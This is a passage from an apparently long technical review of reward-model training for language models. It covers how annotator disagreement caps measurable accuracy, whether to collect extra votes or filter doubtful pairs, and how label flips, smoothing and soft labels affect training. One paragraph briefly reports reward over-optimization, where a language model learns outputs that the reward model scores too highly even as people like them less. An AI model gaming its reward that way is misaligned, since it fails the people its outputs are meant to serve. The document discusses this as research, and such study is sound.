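Some of the model's errors on unanimous pairs may be due to chance agreement, since three annotators choosing at random all agree a quarter of the time. But even in the worst case, where annotators are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the best possible predictor would get 87 to 88% of unanimous pairs right. The model got at most 77%. Lv and colleagues could determine how much of the error comes from the model by reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and split pairs.

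Their other results suggest that better training still improved accuracy. When GPT-5 compared the reports directly, it matched the labels 60% of the time, about 6 points less than the trained model.

### How the test labels move the ceiling

The ceiling on reward-model accuracy depends on how a project turns votes into test labels. The table shows three ways to build a test set from the same pairs, on which raters agree 73% of the time.

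| Test labels | Certain pairs and coin flips | Every pair equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice | 73% | 84% |
| Majority of three raters | 73% | 93% |
| Only pairs on which three raters are unanimous | 89% | 99% |

Majority labels raise the ceiling on reward-model accuracy if raters share a preference but sometimes make mistakes. They don't help on pairs where each rater is equally likely to choose either response, because the majority of three such votes is as random as a single vote. Keeping only unanimous pairs raises the ceiling in both cases, because it removes many of the pairs on which raters are divided.

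An automated judge's measured agreement with people can depend on whether it is compared with individuals or with their majority verdict. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automated judge graded 168 images. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, at or slightly above the average of 0.53 between people. Its kappa with the majority verdict was 0.73. The paper points out that this is higher than the kappa between any two of the people, but the comparison favors the judge because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual.

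Filtering labels by confidence has a similar effect. Stiennon and colleagues selected reward models on a validation set limited to labels above each labeler's confidence threshold, where they expected labelers to agree with researchers 80% of the time. The same model would probably be less accurate on the full data.

A benchmark can go further and include only clear-cut pairs. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped who did what in a summary, their larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time. It also preferred a post's own title to a random one 98.5% of the time, but it matched labelers on only 62% of pairs of summaries from the preference-trained model. Nearly everyone would choose the correct summary or title, so accuracy on those tests can approach 100%. People are much more likely to disagree about which of two good summaries is better.

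Clear-cut pairs are useful for finding faults in a model because nobody can blame a low score on the raters. The same reward model preferred a title to that title repeated twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model. But a high score on such pairs is weak evidence that a model can distinguish between two good outputs. WritingPreferenceBench has a milder form of this problem, since it keeps only pairs on which most annotators saw a clear difference.

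Better instructions for annotators can also raise the ceiling on reward-model accuracy. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle text and images, three annotators judged whether each response was correct. After the researchers improved the instructions, the share of unanimous judgments rose from 61% to 75%. This implies that agreement between two annotators rose from 74% to 83%, and that the ceiling for a model scored against one annotator's labels rose from 74–85% to 83–91%. The share of comparisons without disagreement about which response was better rose from 63% to 75%. Such estimates seem to be rare for reward-model benchmarks, so readers often can't tell how much of a model's error comes from the labels.

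Labels can be wrong even when the ceiling is high. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy against pooled human labels can serve as a lower bound on accuracy against the true answer. This holds if errors in the pooled labels are unrelated to the model's errors, because they then make a good model look worse than it is, but it fails if the model has learned the raters' mistakes. In the earlier example of hurried labelers who favored invented detail, a reward model could match nearly every majority vote and still be wrong about 80% of the time.

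### What more data and larger models added in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

These gains are too small to close the gap to the ceiling without far more data or a much larger model. On summaries from the small imitation-trained model, the reward model was about 10 points below the highest possible ceiling. Closing that gap would have taken more than 400 times as much data, or nearly 30 million comparisons, at 1.1 points per doubling of data, or a model about 40 times larger at 1.8 points per doubling of model size. Both estimates are optimistic, because gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches the ceiling.

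Noisy test labels also make improvements look smaller than they are. If raters prefer one summary by 60% to 40%, a model that switches from the wrong choice to the right one gains only 20 points of expected accuracy on that pair. If raters were nearly unanimous, the gain would be close to 100 points. The paper does not make clear whether the 2020 figures come from the set of confident labels. If they do, the gains on ordinary labels would probably be smaller. The figures are also too old to show how today's much larger models improve with more data.

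### Whether the ceiling is structural

Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, argues that preference training has a "structural" ceiling. He says annotators disagree on 30–50% of subtle comparisons because human judgment really varies, so models trained on preferences stop improving at that level. In his view, more computing power only amplifies the noise. He proposes training models to satisfy explicit rules that a program or another model can check.

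Ball is right that buying more computers will not make people agree more often. But the same disagreement rate is consistent with a range of ceilings on reward-model accuracy. If raters disagree on 30% of pairs, the ceiling could be anywhere from 70% to 82%. It would be as low as 50% only if they disagreed on half of all pairs, which would mean that raters were equally likely to choose either response in every pair.

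More computing power doesn't necessarily amplify noise. A larger model may be better at finding the pattern that random mistakes obscure, and in the 2020 experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, larger models were more accurate on the same kind of data. A large model can memorize individual labels if it sees them many times, but Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by going through the data only once. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work by Im and Li, who found that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data is well structured. Noise in the training labels mostly increases the number of labels a model needs, while noise in the test labels limits measured accuracy.

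Ball also cites evidence that a language model's reward can keep rising while people like its outputs less. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a summarization model too hard against an early reward model. It happens because the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly, which could happen even if raters never disagreed.

Ball's annotation study suggests that the limit disagreement places on reward-model accuracy depends on what annotators are asked. Five annotators judged 500 outputs, with a kappa of 0.42 when he asked a general question such as whether an answer was good medical advice. On the same outputs, kappa rose to 0.73 when he asked whether the answer recommended only approved drugs and flagged contraindications, and to 0.98 when annotators ran a program that checked a rule and reported the result.

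The narrower question also misses some flaws, since advice can mention only approved drugs and still be confusing. Ball accepts that some qualities, including beautiful prose, originality and humor, can't be reduced to rules. Disagreement may not be the main obstacle even for these qualities. Spangher and colleagues found at least moderate human agreement on most of the hard-to-convey concepts for which they had human data, so some of the models' difficulty must have another cause.

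In matters of taste, disagreement limits how accurately a model can predict individual readers' choices. If readers split 60 to 40 on every pair of stories, a model that gives each story the same score for every reader can't correctly predict a random reader's choice more than 60% of the time. But a developer may only want to know which story most readers prefer. With labels from a large enough panel, a model could identify that story in nearly every pair, even though 40% of readers would disagree with the model's pick each time.

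## Collecting several votes per pair, or discarding doubtful pairs

Large panels are expensive, so most projects must decide how to spread a limited number of votes. With 30,000 votes, a project can collect three on each of 10,000 pairs or one on each of 30,000. It can also collect single votes and discard the ones it trusts least. For the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one vote per pair to cover more pairs, and found that discarding doubtful labels generally made their reward model worse.

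### What three votes add

On the Reddit comparisons that had votes from several labelers, a single labeler matched a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers did so 77% of the time.

The gain we should expect depends on why labelers disagree. If every pair is equally noisy, 72% agreement means that each rater picks the better summary about 83% of the time. A majority of three then picks it more often:

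0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 92%

A researcher who is also right 83% of the time agrees with this majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78%

If everyone instead agrees on some pairs in the dataset and chooses at random on the rest, the majority vote matches a researcher 72% of the time, no more often than a single labeler does.

The measured 77% is close to the first prediction, so much of the disagreement was probably noise that voting can reduce. Raters may still have split evenly on some pairs, since we would also get 77% if they did so on one pair in five and 87% of them preferred the same summary on the rest.

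The result comes from a subset of the data that may not resemble the rest, and Stiennon and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for it. If there were 300 comparisons, each rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that labelers and researchers share a criterion, as they seem to have done in 2020 but not in 2019.

Each further vote adds less. With equal noise, five votes would raise agreement with a researcher to about 81%, and no number of votes could raise it above 83%, because the researcher also makes mistakes. A project can save money by asking for a third vote only when the first two differ. At 72% agreement, this happens on 28% of pairs, so a majority of three needs an average of 2.3 votes.

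### More votes or more pairs

Tripling the number of pairs would raise the reward model's accuracy by about 1.7 points, at the 2020 rate of 1.1 points per doubling of the data. Collecting three votes per pair raised agreement with researchers by 5 points, so repeated votes may look like the better use of the extra labels.

The 5-point gain is in the labels, while the 1.7-point gain is in the model's predictions on new pairs. Better labels do not improve the model by the same amount, because training already averages out many random mistakes.

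Suppose a reward model has to learn whether a summary should include the question the writer of the post is asking. In each pair, exactly one summary includes it, and that summary is better in 60% of pairs. The project has 300 votes.

| | One vote on 300 pairs | Three votes on 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 83% | 92% |
| Chosen summary includes the question | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| Standard error | 2.9 points | 4.9 points |
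| Distance from an even split | 2.3 standard errors | 1.7 standard errors |

The pattern is stronger in the majority labels, but the single votes give better evidence that it is real, because in this example a majority label is worth about 1.6 single labels and requires at least 2.3 votes.

This is only a calculation, and Stiennon and colleagues do not report training reward models on both kinds of dataset. The calculation also assumes that new pairs are easy to get. Repeated votes make more sense if each prompt has to come from a specialist, or if an AI agent needs hours to produce each output.

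Repeated votes are more useful in a test set. If a reward model picks the better output 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the labelers', it will score about 70% against single votes and 75% against the majority of three. Adding more pairs with single votes narrows the margin of error around 70% but does not bring the score closer to 80%.

Collecting repeated votes on a test set also takes relatively little labeling. Two extra votes per pair add 2,000 votes for a test set of 1,000 pairs, compared with 128,000 for a training set of 64,000 pairs, and the project can use the test set for every model it trains. However, if the only goal is to find out which of two models is better, single votes on more pairs usually work better, for the same reason as in training.

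### Why dropping weak labels did not help in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out training labels below each labeler's confidence threshold. These labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but including them was still better than omitting them. They also tried leaving out labelers who agreed less often with others, which did not help either.

Suppose the project has 300 single votes, 83% of them right, and adds 100 votes from a weaker labeler. The evidence improves from 2.3 standard errors to 2.4 if that labeler is right 70% of the time, but falls to 2.2 if the labeler is right only 60% of the time, because the extra votes then add more noise than information. The break-even accuracy is about 65%.

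The weaker labelers in 2020 were probably above this point. The least proficient matched researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, but researchers matched each other no more often on similar pairs. If two people are equally accurate and agree 65% of the time, each is right about 77% of the time.

A model trained only on confident choices may also learn to exaggerate small differences, because its training data has no split votes to bring the scores closer together.

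### Training on pairs with high or low agreement

Gooding and Mansoor made four training sets of 2,000 pairs from Reddit comparisons with more than one vote. They chose pairs with the highest agreement for the first set and the lowest for the second, favoring pairs with many votes in both. The third set had a spread of agreement levels similar to the original data's, and the fourth was a random sample.

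They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on the spread set improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The model trained on the low-agreement set improved slowly and stayed clearly behind the other three. The paper shows these accuracies only as curves.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with the expert ratings in SummEval, the collection of news summaries on which experts and crowd workers had disagreed. The table gives the rank correlation for each set's most accurate model.

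| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The low-agreement pairs gave a poor result because their 2,000 labels contain little information. When raters split almost evenly, the recorded winner is close to arbitrary.

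The advantage of the spread set is less certain. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model benefits from seeing both easy and hard examples, but they acknowledge that the random set had a similar distribution of agreement. The random set also has the highest average correlation in the table.

Small differences between these models may be due to chance. With 1,267 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the training data and the random starting weights affected their reward models, so they trained 3 to 10 versions and kept the best. Gooding and Mansoor describe only one model per training set.

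They also used each reward model to train a small summarization model. The spread set again did best and the low-agreement set worst, as measured by ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE is a weak measure of quality, because Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched labelers' choices only about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models and about 50% on summaries from a preference-trained model.

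The experiment shows that a project should not train only on pairs that split its raters, but not that it should delete such pairs from a larger dataset. Every training set had 2,000 pairs, so the low-agreement pairs took the place of better ones. A direct test of deletion would compare a full dataset with the same dataset without its most disputed pairs.

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a project can automatically generate pairs with an obvious winner, for example by adding grammatical errors to one summary, and use its labelers only for comparisons that need human judgment.

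### Removing pairs with similar scores

Most comparisons have only one vote, so a project cannot filter them by agreement. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, use a reward model to estimate which pairs are close. They train an initial model on all the data, use it to score both responses in each pair, remove the pairs with the smallest score differences, and train a new reward model on the rest.

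They argue that asking people directly would cost too much. They calculate that estimating a pair's vote share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 81 to 97 votes when the true share is between 30% and 70%.

They also offer a mathematical argument for the filter. A single vote gives all the weight to one output, whereas a large panel would divide the weight, for example 73 to 27. For one pair, the squared difference between the two losses is

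(1 − p)² × (score gap)²

where p is the share of raters who would choose the recorded winner. Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with a high p are better for training, because a high p makes the first factor small.

The argument has two weaknesses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p depends on the score gap, but the formula for a whole dataset averages the two factors separately. Their product, calculated for each pair, is 0 when the scores are equal, rises to about 0.08 at a gap of 1.3 points, and falls to 0.02 at a gap of 3. The closest pairs therefore distort the loss least. The argument also assumes that the recorded winner is always the more popular output, so it doesn't cover the mistaken labels that a filter should catch.

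Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs, 12 times each, from the Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers matched researchers only about 63% of the time. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences between the initial reward model's scores, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half, and it matched the human label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, it was unanimous on fewer than 40%, and it seems to have matched the human label less than half the time. Small score differences therefore marked pairs whose labels were hard to reproduce.

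Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved the reward model's "calibrated accuracy" and led to better language models, as judged by GPT-4. Calibrated accuracy depends on the size of the score differences, so it can rise when a model becomes more confident, even if it ranks no more pairs correctly. For example, if a model is right on 70% of pairs and every score gap is one point, it gives the human choice an average probability of 59%. If every gap grows to three points and the rankings stay the same, the average rises to 68%.

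### Checking labels with people and models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a much larger cleaning effort. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. Their method has two stages:

1. **Human-guided labeling.** Over eight rounds, they built up about a million pairs. People checked some of the labels and could use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labeled the rest, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each round, the researchers looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes.
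2. **Automatic filtering.** For the remaining millions, they kept a label if their best reward model agreed with it, and otherwise asked language models to decide. They also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked labels and used it as a second check.

Human checking seems to have made the largest difference. In an experiment on the first round, it raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

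How people checked the labels also mattered. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points, from a starting score of 71.0. Guidance on what to look for in each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search tools increased it to 3.2. The three versions used different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets before this experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real.

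Adding 12 million unchecked pairs in the second stage did not improve on the initial reward model. Extra pairs are therefore a good alternative to extra votes only if their labels are reasonably accurate.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed labels from the 14 million discarded pairs and added them to the training data. The average score of their largest reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would only produce more random labels, so this gain suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong rather than close calls. Most of the dataset's labels probably came from language models, so this result does not justify reversing human labelers' choices.

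### Auditing existing datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to check five public datasets for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues treat the 20–30% of pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label as possible labeling errors, but many could be the reward model's errors. The reward models for Reddit summaries and InstructGPT matched labelers only about 70% of the time, so a match rate of 70–80% would not be surprising even if the labels were correct.

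Even so, removing the contradicted pairs raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The researchers trained two language models on each dataset, with and without those pairs, and the score rose in all ten comparisons.

The same filter did not work well on its own when the researchers combined the five datasets. One of the language models scored 51.7 after training on the filtered combination, compared with 54.0 after training on the best single dataset unfiltered. When the researchers also selected for prompt quality and restored underrepresented tasks, the score rose to 56.0.

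The mix of tasks probably explains part of this difference. An early version of the combined dataset, filtered by reward and prompt quality, was 29% information-seeking questions, compared with 49% in the best single dataset. A filter can therefore remove bad labels and still harm a dataset by removing too many pairs of one kind.

### When a reward model selects its own training data

Filtering with a reward model can be circular. The initial model learns any bias in its training labels. If researchers then delete the labels that differ from the model's predictions, the next model is trained on less evidence against that bias.

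The Reddit reward model's bias toward length shows how this could happen. The model preferred improved summaries less often when the edit had shortened them. Suppose the project kept only labels that matched the model's preferences, and that those preferences were otherwise unrelated to the labelers' votes. At the rates measured on the edited summaries, this filter would delete more than a third of the votes for shortened versions but only about a tenth of the votes for lengthened ones. The next reward model would then probably favor length even more.

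If the project also applies the filter to the test set, the remaining labels are those the model already predicts, so measured accuracy will rise even if the new model is worse. The project should therefore keep all the test labels, or at least have people decide which ones to remove.

The filter used by Lin and colleagues is less circular than one that deletes labels the model contradicts. It ignores which output the labeler chose, so it keeps pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the labeler. These pairs can include both evidence against the model's bias and clear labeling mistakes. The initial model was also trained on the labels it helps to filter, so it may have memorized some of them.

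*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) proposes training two reward models that select data for each other. The paper finds that noisy labels tend to have a high loss, meaning that a model gives the recorded choice a low probability. A correct label on an unusual prompt can also have a high loss. A second model can help if the first has memorized a few random mistakes, but it is less likely to help if both have learned the same preference for long answers.

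Another approach uses labels from outside the training set. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) estimates how each training pair affects a model's performance on separate validation data, and removes pairs that seem to lower it. If people have checked the validation labels carefully, this can reveal a bias in the training data. The paper reports promising results, but on only one small dataset.

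### Why filtering helped in some projects

The projects that tested filters started with different labels and measured success in different ways.

| Project | Labels | What the filter removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained contractors | Low-confidence labels, weaker labelers | No improvement in reward-model accuracy, and often a loss |
| Lin and colleagues | Crowd workers | Pairs with similar scores | Higher calibrated accuracy, better language models according to GPT-4 |
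| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | Public datasets, largely machine-labeled | Labels that people or models rejected | Higher scores on seven reward-model benchmarks |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Public datasets with human or machine labels | Labels that a reward model contradicted | Higher language-model scores within each dataset |

Label quality probably explains much of the difference. The contractors' doubtful labels were still right often enough to be useful, whereas some labels in the other datasets may have been wrong often enough to do harm. The benchmarks may also favor filtering. Many of them test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, where one answer is clearly better, so training without close pairs does little damage. It may do more damage when a model has to choose between two good stories.

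Researchers with carefully collected human labels should therefore be slow to delete them. They can instead use a reward model to decide which pairs should get extra votes. With 30,000 pairs that have one vote each, for example, they could collect 4,000 more votes, two for each of the 2,000 pairs where the model most confidently predicts the opposite of the label. They should also recheck a random sample of the labels that match the model's predictions, preferably with raters from outside the original team, because if the model has learned a bias from the labelers, its predictions will match the biased labels.

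## Training a reward model on labels that conflict

Extra votes can correct a wrong label, but on some pairs they only confirm that people disagree. Researchers then have to decide what the disagreement means. The reward model should ignore dissenting votes that are mistakes, but if it also ignores those that reflect reasonable differences in taste, it will serve the dissenters badly.

### Why people disagree about chatbot responses

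*Diverging Preferences* looks for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, the dataset with expert and crowd labels, four people compared each pair of responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five crowd workers scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

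The researchers listed ten causes of divergence, based on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each, agreeing with a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other acts the part | 20% | 22% |
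| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to explain how to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
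| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | A wrong method for a mathematics problem | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes rather than mistakes.

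The table supports a weaker conclusion because the researchers assigned causes by examining the pairs. "Verbosity" therefore means only that the responses differ in length in a way that could divide readers. Many pairs that everyone agrees on probably differ in length too, so measuring how much length contributes to disagreement would require comparing the disputed pairs with those. Some dissenting votes may also be careless, even where a difference in taste is plausible.

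The study's second finding is that reward models gave about as large a score gap to pairs that divided raters as to pairs that did not. The researchers trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, using either the majority label or every individual vote, and tested them on 500 new pairs. A model that captured disagreement would give the two responses in a divisive pair similar scores, so the researchers measured how well a small score gap identified pairs on which raters had strong but opposite preferences. Guessing would give 0.50 on this measure, and the models got between 0.44 and 0.49.

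This is unsurprising for models trained on majority labels, because a three-to-one vote and a four-to-none vote produce the same label. Training on every vote should have brought the scores of the two responses in a divisive pair closer together, but the model also has to predict from the text alone that a new pair will divide people. The study's definitions make that harder because they exclude pairs on which nobody felt strongly. The remaining divisive pairs probably contain very different responses, and a model may react to the size of the difference without detecting that people value it differently.

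### What random flips do

Suppose a share P of raters truly prefers output A, and each recorded label has a probability e of being the wrong way round, whatever the outputs contain. The share of recorded labels that favor A is then

recorded share = (1 − 2e)P + e

With P = 0.9 and e = 0.15, the recorded share is 0.78. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will learn a score gap of log(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 instead of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. It still ranks A above B, but the preference looks weaker than it is. The loss is greatest for strong preferences:

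| True share for A | True gap | Recorded share with 15% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84.3% | 1.68 |

Flips also make the data inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model. If 90% of raters prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the true score gap between A and C is 4.39. After 15% of labels are flipped, the A–B and B–C labels imply a gap of 2.53 between A and C, but the A–C labels imply only 1.67. No set of scores can fit all three pairs exactly.

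The labels still favor the better output as long as fewer than half of them are flipped. Above that point they favor the worse one, and this can't be detected from the labels alone, because a flip rate of 85% with every preference reversed would produce the same data as a rate of 15%. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate under this noise model and notes that it is identifiable only below one half. The estimate uses comparisons that the reward model did not train on, because a model that has partly memorized wrong labels makes the rate look too low.

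Random flips also increase the data a model needs. For a close pair, flips at rate e multiply the difference from an even split by 1 − 2e without making the votes less variable, so the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². That is about twice as many labels at a flip rate of 15% and six times as many at 30%. In simulations for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend found without noise persisted but was less tight, and the researchers suspect that seeing it clearly would take more comparisons.

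*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the effect on real models by randomly swapping labels in Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' choices. The average score gap halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were swapped for one with 2 billion. With a perfect fit, the gap would halve at 25% or below, so the larger model apparently stayed more confident than its labels justified.

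Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a project that tracks only accuracy could easily miss the problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found similar resilience. Replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%.

Smaller score gaps matter little if the project only uses the reward model to rank outputs. They matter more if the project uses it to train a language model, because training usually balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling the weight of that penalty. The project can compensate by rescaling the scores if all the gaps shrank by about the same proportion.

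### Errors that depend on content

Errors do more damage when they favor a particular kind of output. For example, if raters judge carefully on four-fifths of comparisons, choosing the longer output on the remaining fifth does more damage than choosing at random, which is the same as a 10% flip rate.

| Careful raters who prefer the shorter output | Recorded share if the rest are random | Recorded share if the rest favor length |
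|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 72% |
| 60% | 58% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 18% | 8% |

In the second row, most careful raters prefer the shorter output, but the habit makes most recorded labels favor the longer one. In the third row, careful raters are indifferent, but the reward model learns to score longer outputs higher because nothing in its training data shows that these votes have a different source from the others.

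Random label errors can also make a reward model more dependent on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped, which left the labels with no information about quality. The paper may use different correlation measures for the two figures.

Wu also found that swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the model's signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This is surprising because reversing the labels changes the target by only 10 points when raters split 55 to 45, compared with 90 points when they split 95 to 5. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what the model learns, but the result needs an independent test before a project relies on it.

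### Correcting and smoothing labels

If a project knows the flip rate, it can undo the average effect of flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss for direct preference optimization, and the same correction works for a reward model:

loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.15, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.21 and the reversed label a weight of −0.21. When 78% of the labels favor A, the weights average 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B, which restores the original preference. At e = 0.5 the denominator is 0, because the labels contain no information.

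The correction is sensitive to the estimate of e. If the true rate is 15% but the project assumes 20%, the corrected share for A is (0.78 − 0.20)/0.60, or 97%, and the gap grows to 3.4 points. According to the guide, rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. But if the project estimates its rate from how often raters disagree, it will treat every minority opinion as an error and remove it. Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also show that assuming a positive flip rate can increase a method's errors.

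The negative weight also lets the loss on a single pair fall without limit as the score gap widens, which pushes a model that can memorize individual labels toward extreme confidence in them.

Label smoothing takes the opposite approach and makes the model less confident. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, use the loss

loss = −(1 − α) log P(chosen) − α log P(rejected)

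where P is the model's probability for each output and α is a small number that the researchers choose. With α = 0.1, even a pair with unanimous votes has a best gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, instead of an unlimited one. Smoothing does not undo flips. In the example with 78% of labels for A, it reduces the target to 72% and the gap from 1.27 to 0.96. Its benefit is that a model can no longer lower its loss by becoming ever more certain of labels it has memorized.

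Wang and colleagues saw this benefit on pairs with apparently obvious winners. They trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data and measured preference strength as the average gap between the two responses' scores. When they trained a new model on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, its training loss quickly fell to nearly 0 while its validation loss rose. Smoothing the labels improved its performance considerably, although the paper shows this only as curves.

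About 25% of training pairs had a negative average score gap, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher. On the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 16% of the time, compared with 96% on the 500 with the highest. This is good evidence that the score gap identifies doubtful labels. However, all ten models were trained on the same labels in different orders, so their scores are not independent, and GPT-4 may share some of their biases.

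Smoothing treats every pair alike unless the project varies α. It therefore adds no information about which pairs divide people.

### Soft labels from several votes

A soft label is the share of raters who chose an output. If that share is q for output A, the loss is

loss = −q log P(A) − (1 − q) log P(B)

If three of four votes favor A, a reward model trained on the vote share fits best when it scores A above B by log 3, or about 1.10. Training on the four votes separately gives the same result. A majority label would discard the dissenting vote and push the scores further apart.

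A few votes give only a rough estimate of how divided people are. If 75% of all raters prefer A, four raters will still be unanimous about a third of the time. The model has to average over many similar pairs to learn that raters disagree about them.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft and majority labels on several datasets. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P (a collection of human preferences). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The last two rows are for methods that also predict a variance.

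| Training data | Method | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref | Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
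| HelpSteer3 | Soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Soft labels gave better probabilities on PPE-P in both cases, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. The models trained on majority labels were so overconfident on that benchmark that predicting 50% every time would have given a better Brier score. In *Diverging Preferences*, training on every vote gave 64.8% accuracy on MultiPref, compared with 66.3% for majority labels, but with 500 test pairs the difference could be due to chance. Soft labels are therefore useful mainly when a project needs to know how strong a preference is.

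### Margins based on estimated disagreement

Most datasets have only one vote per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated disagreement for such data by asking a language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge each pair ten times with some randomness. They turned its votes into a margin m, which is 0 for a split of five to five, 0.6 for eight to two, and 1 for a unanimous vote. The loss becomes

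loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

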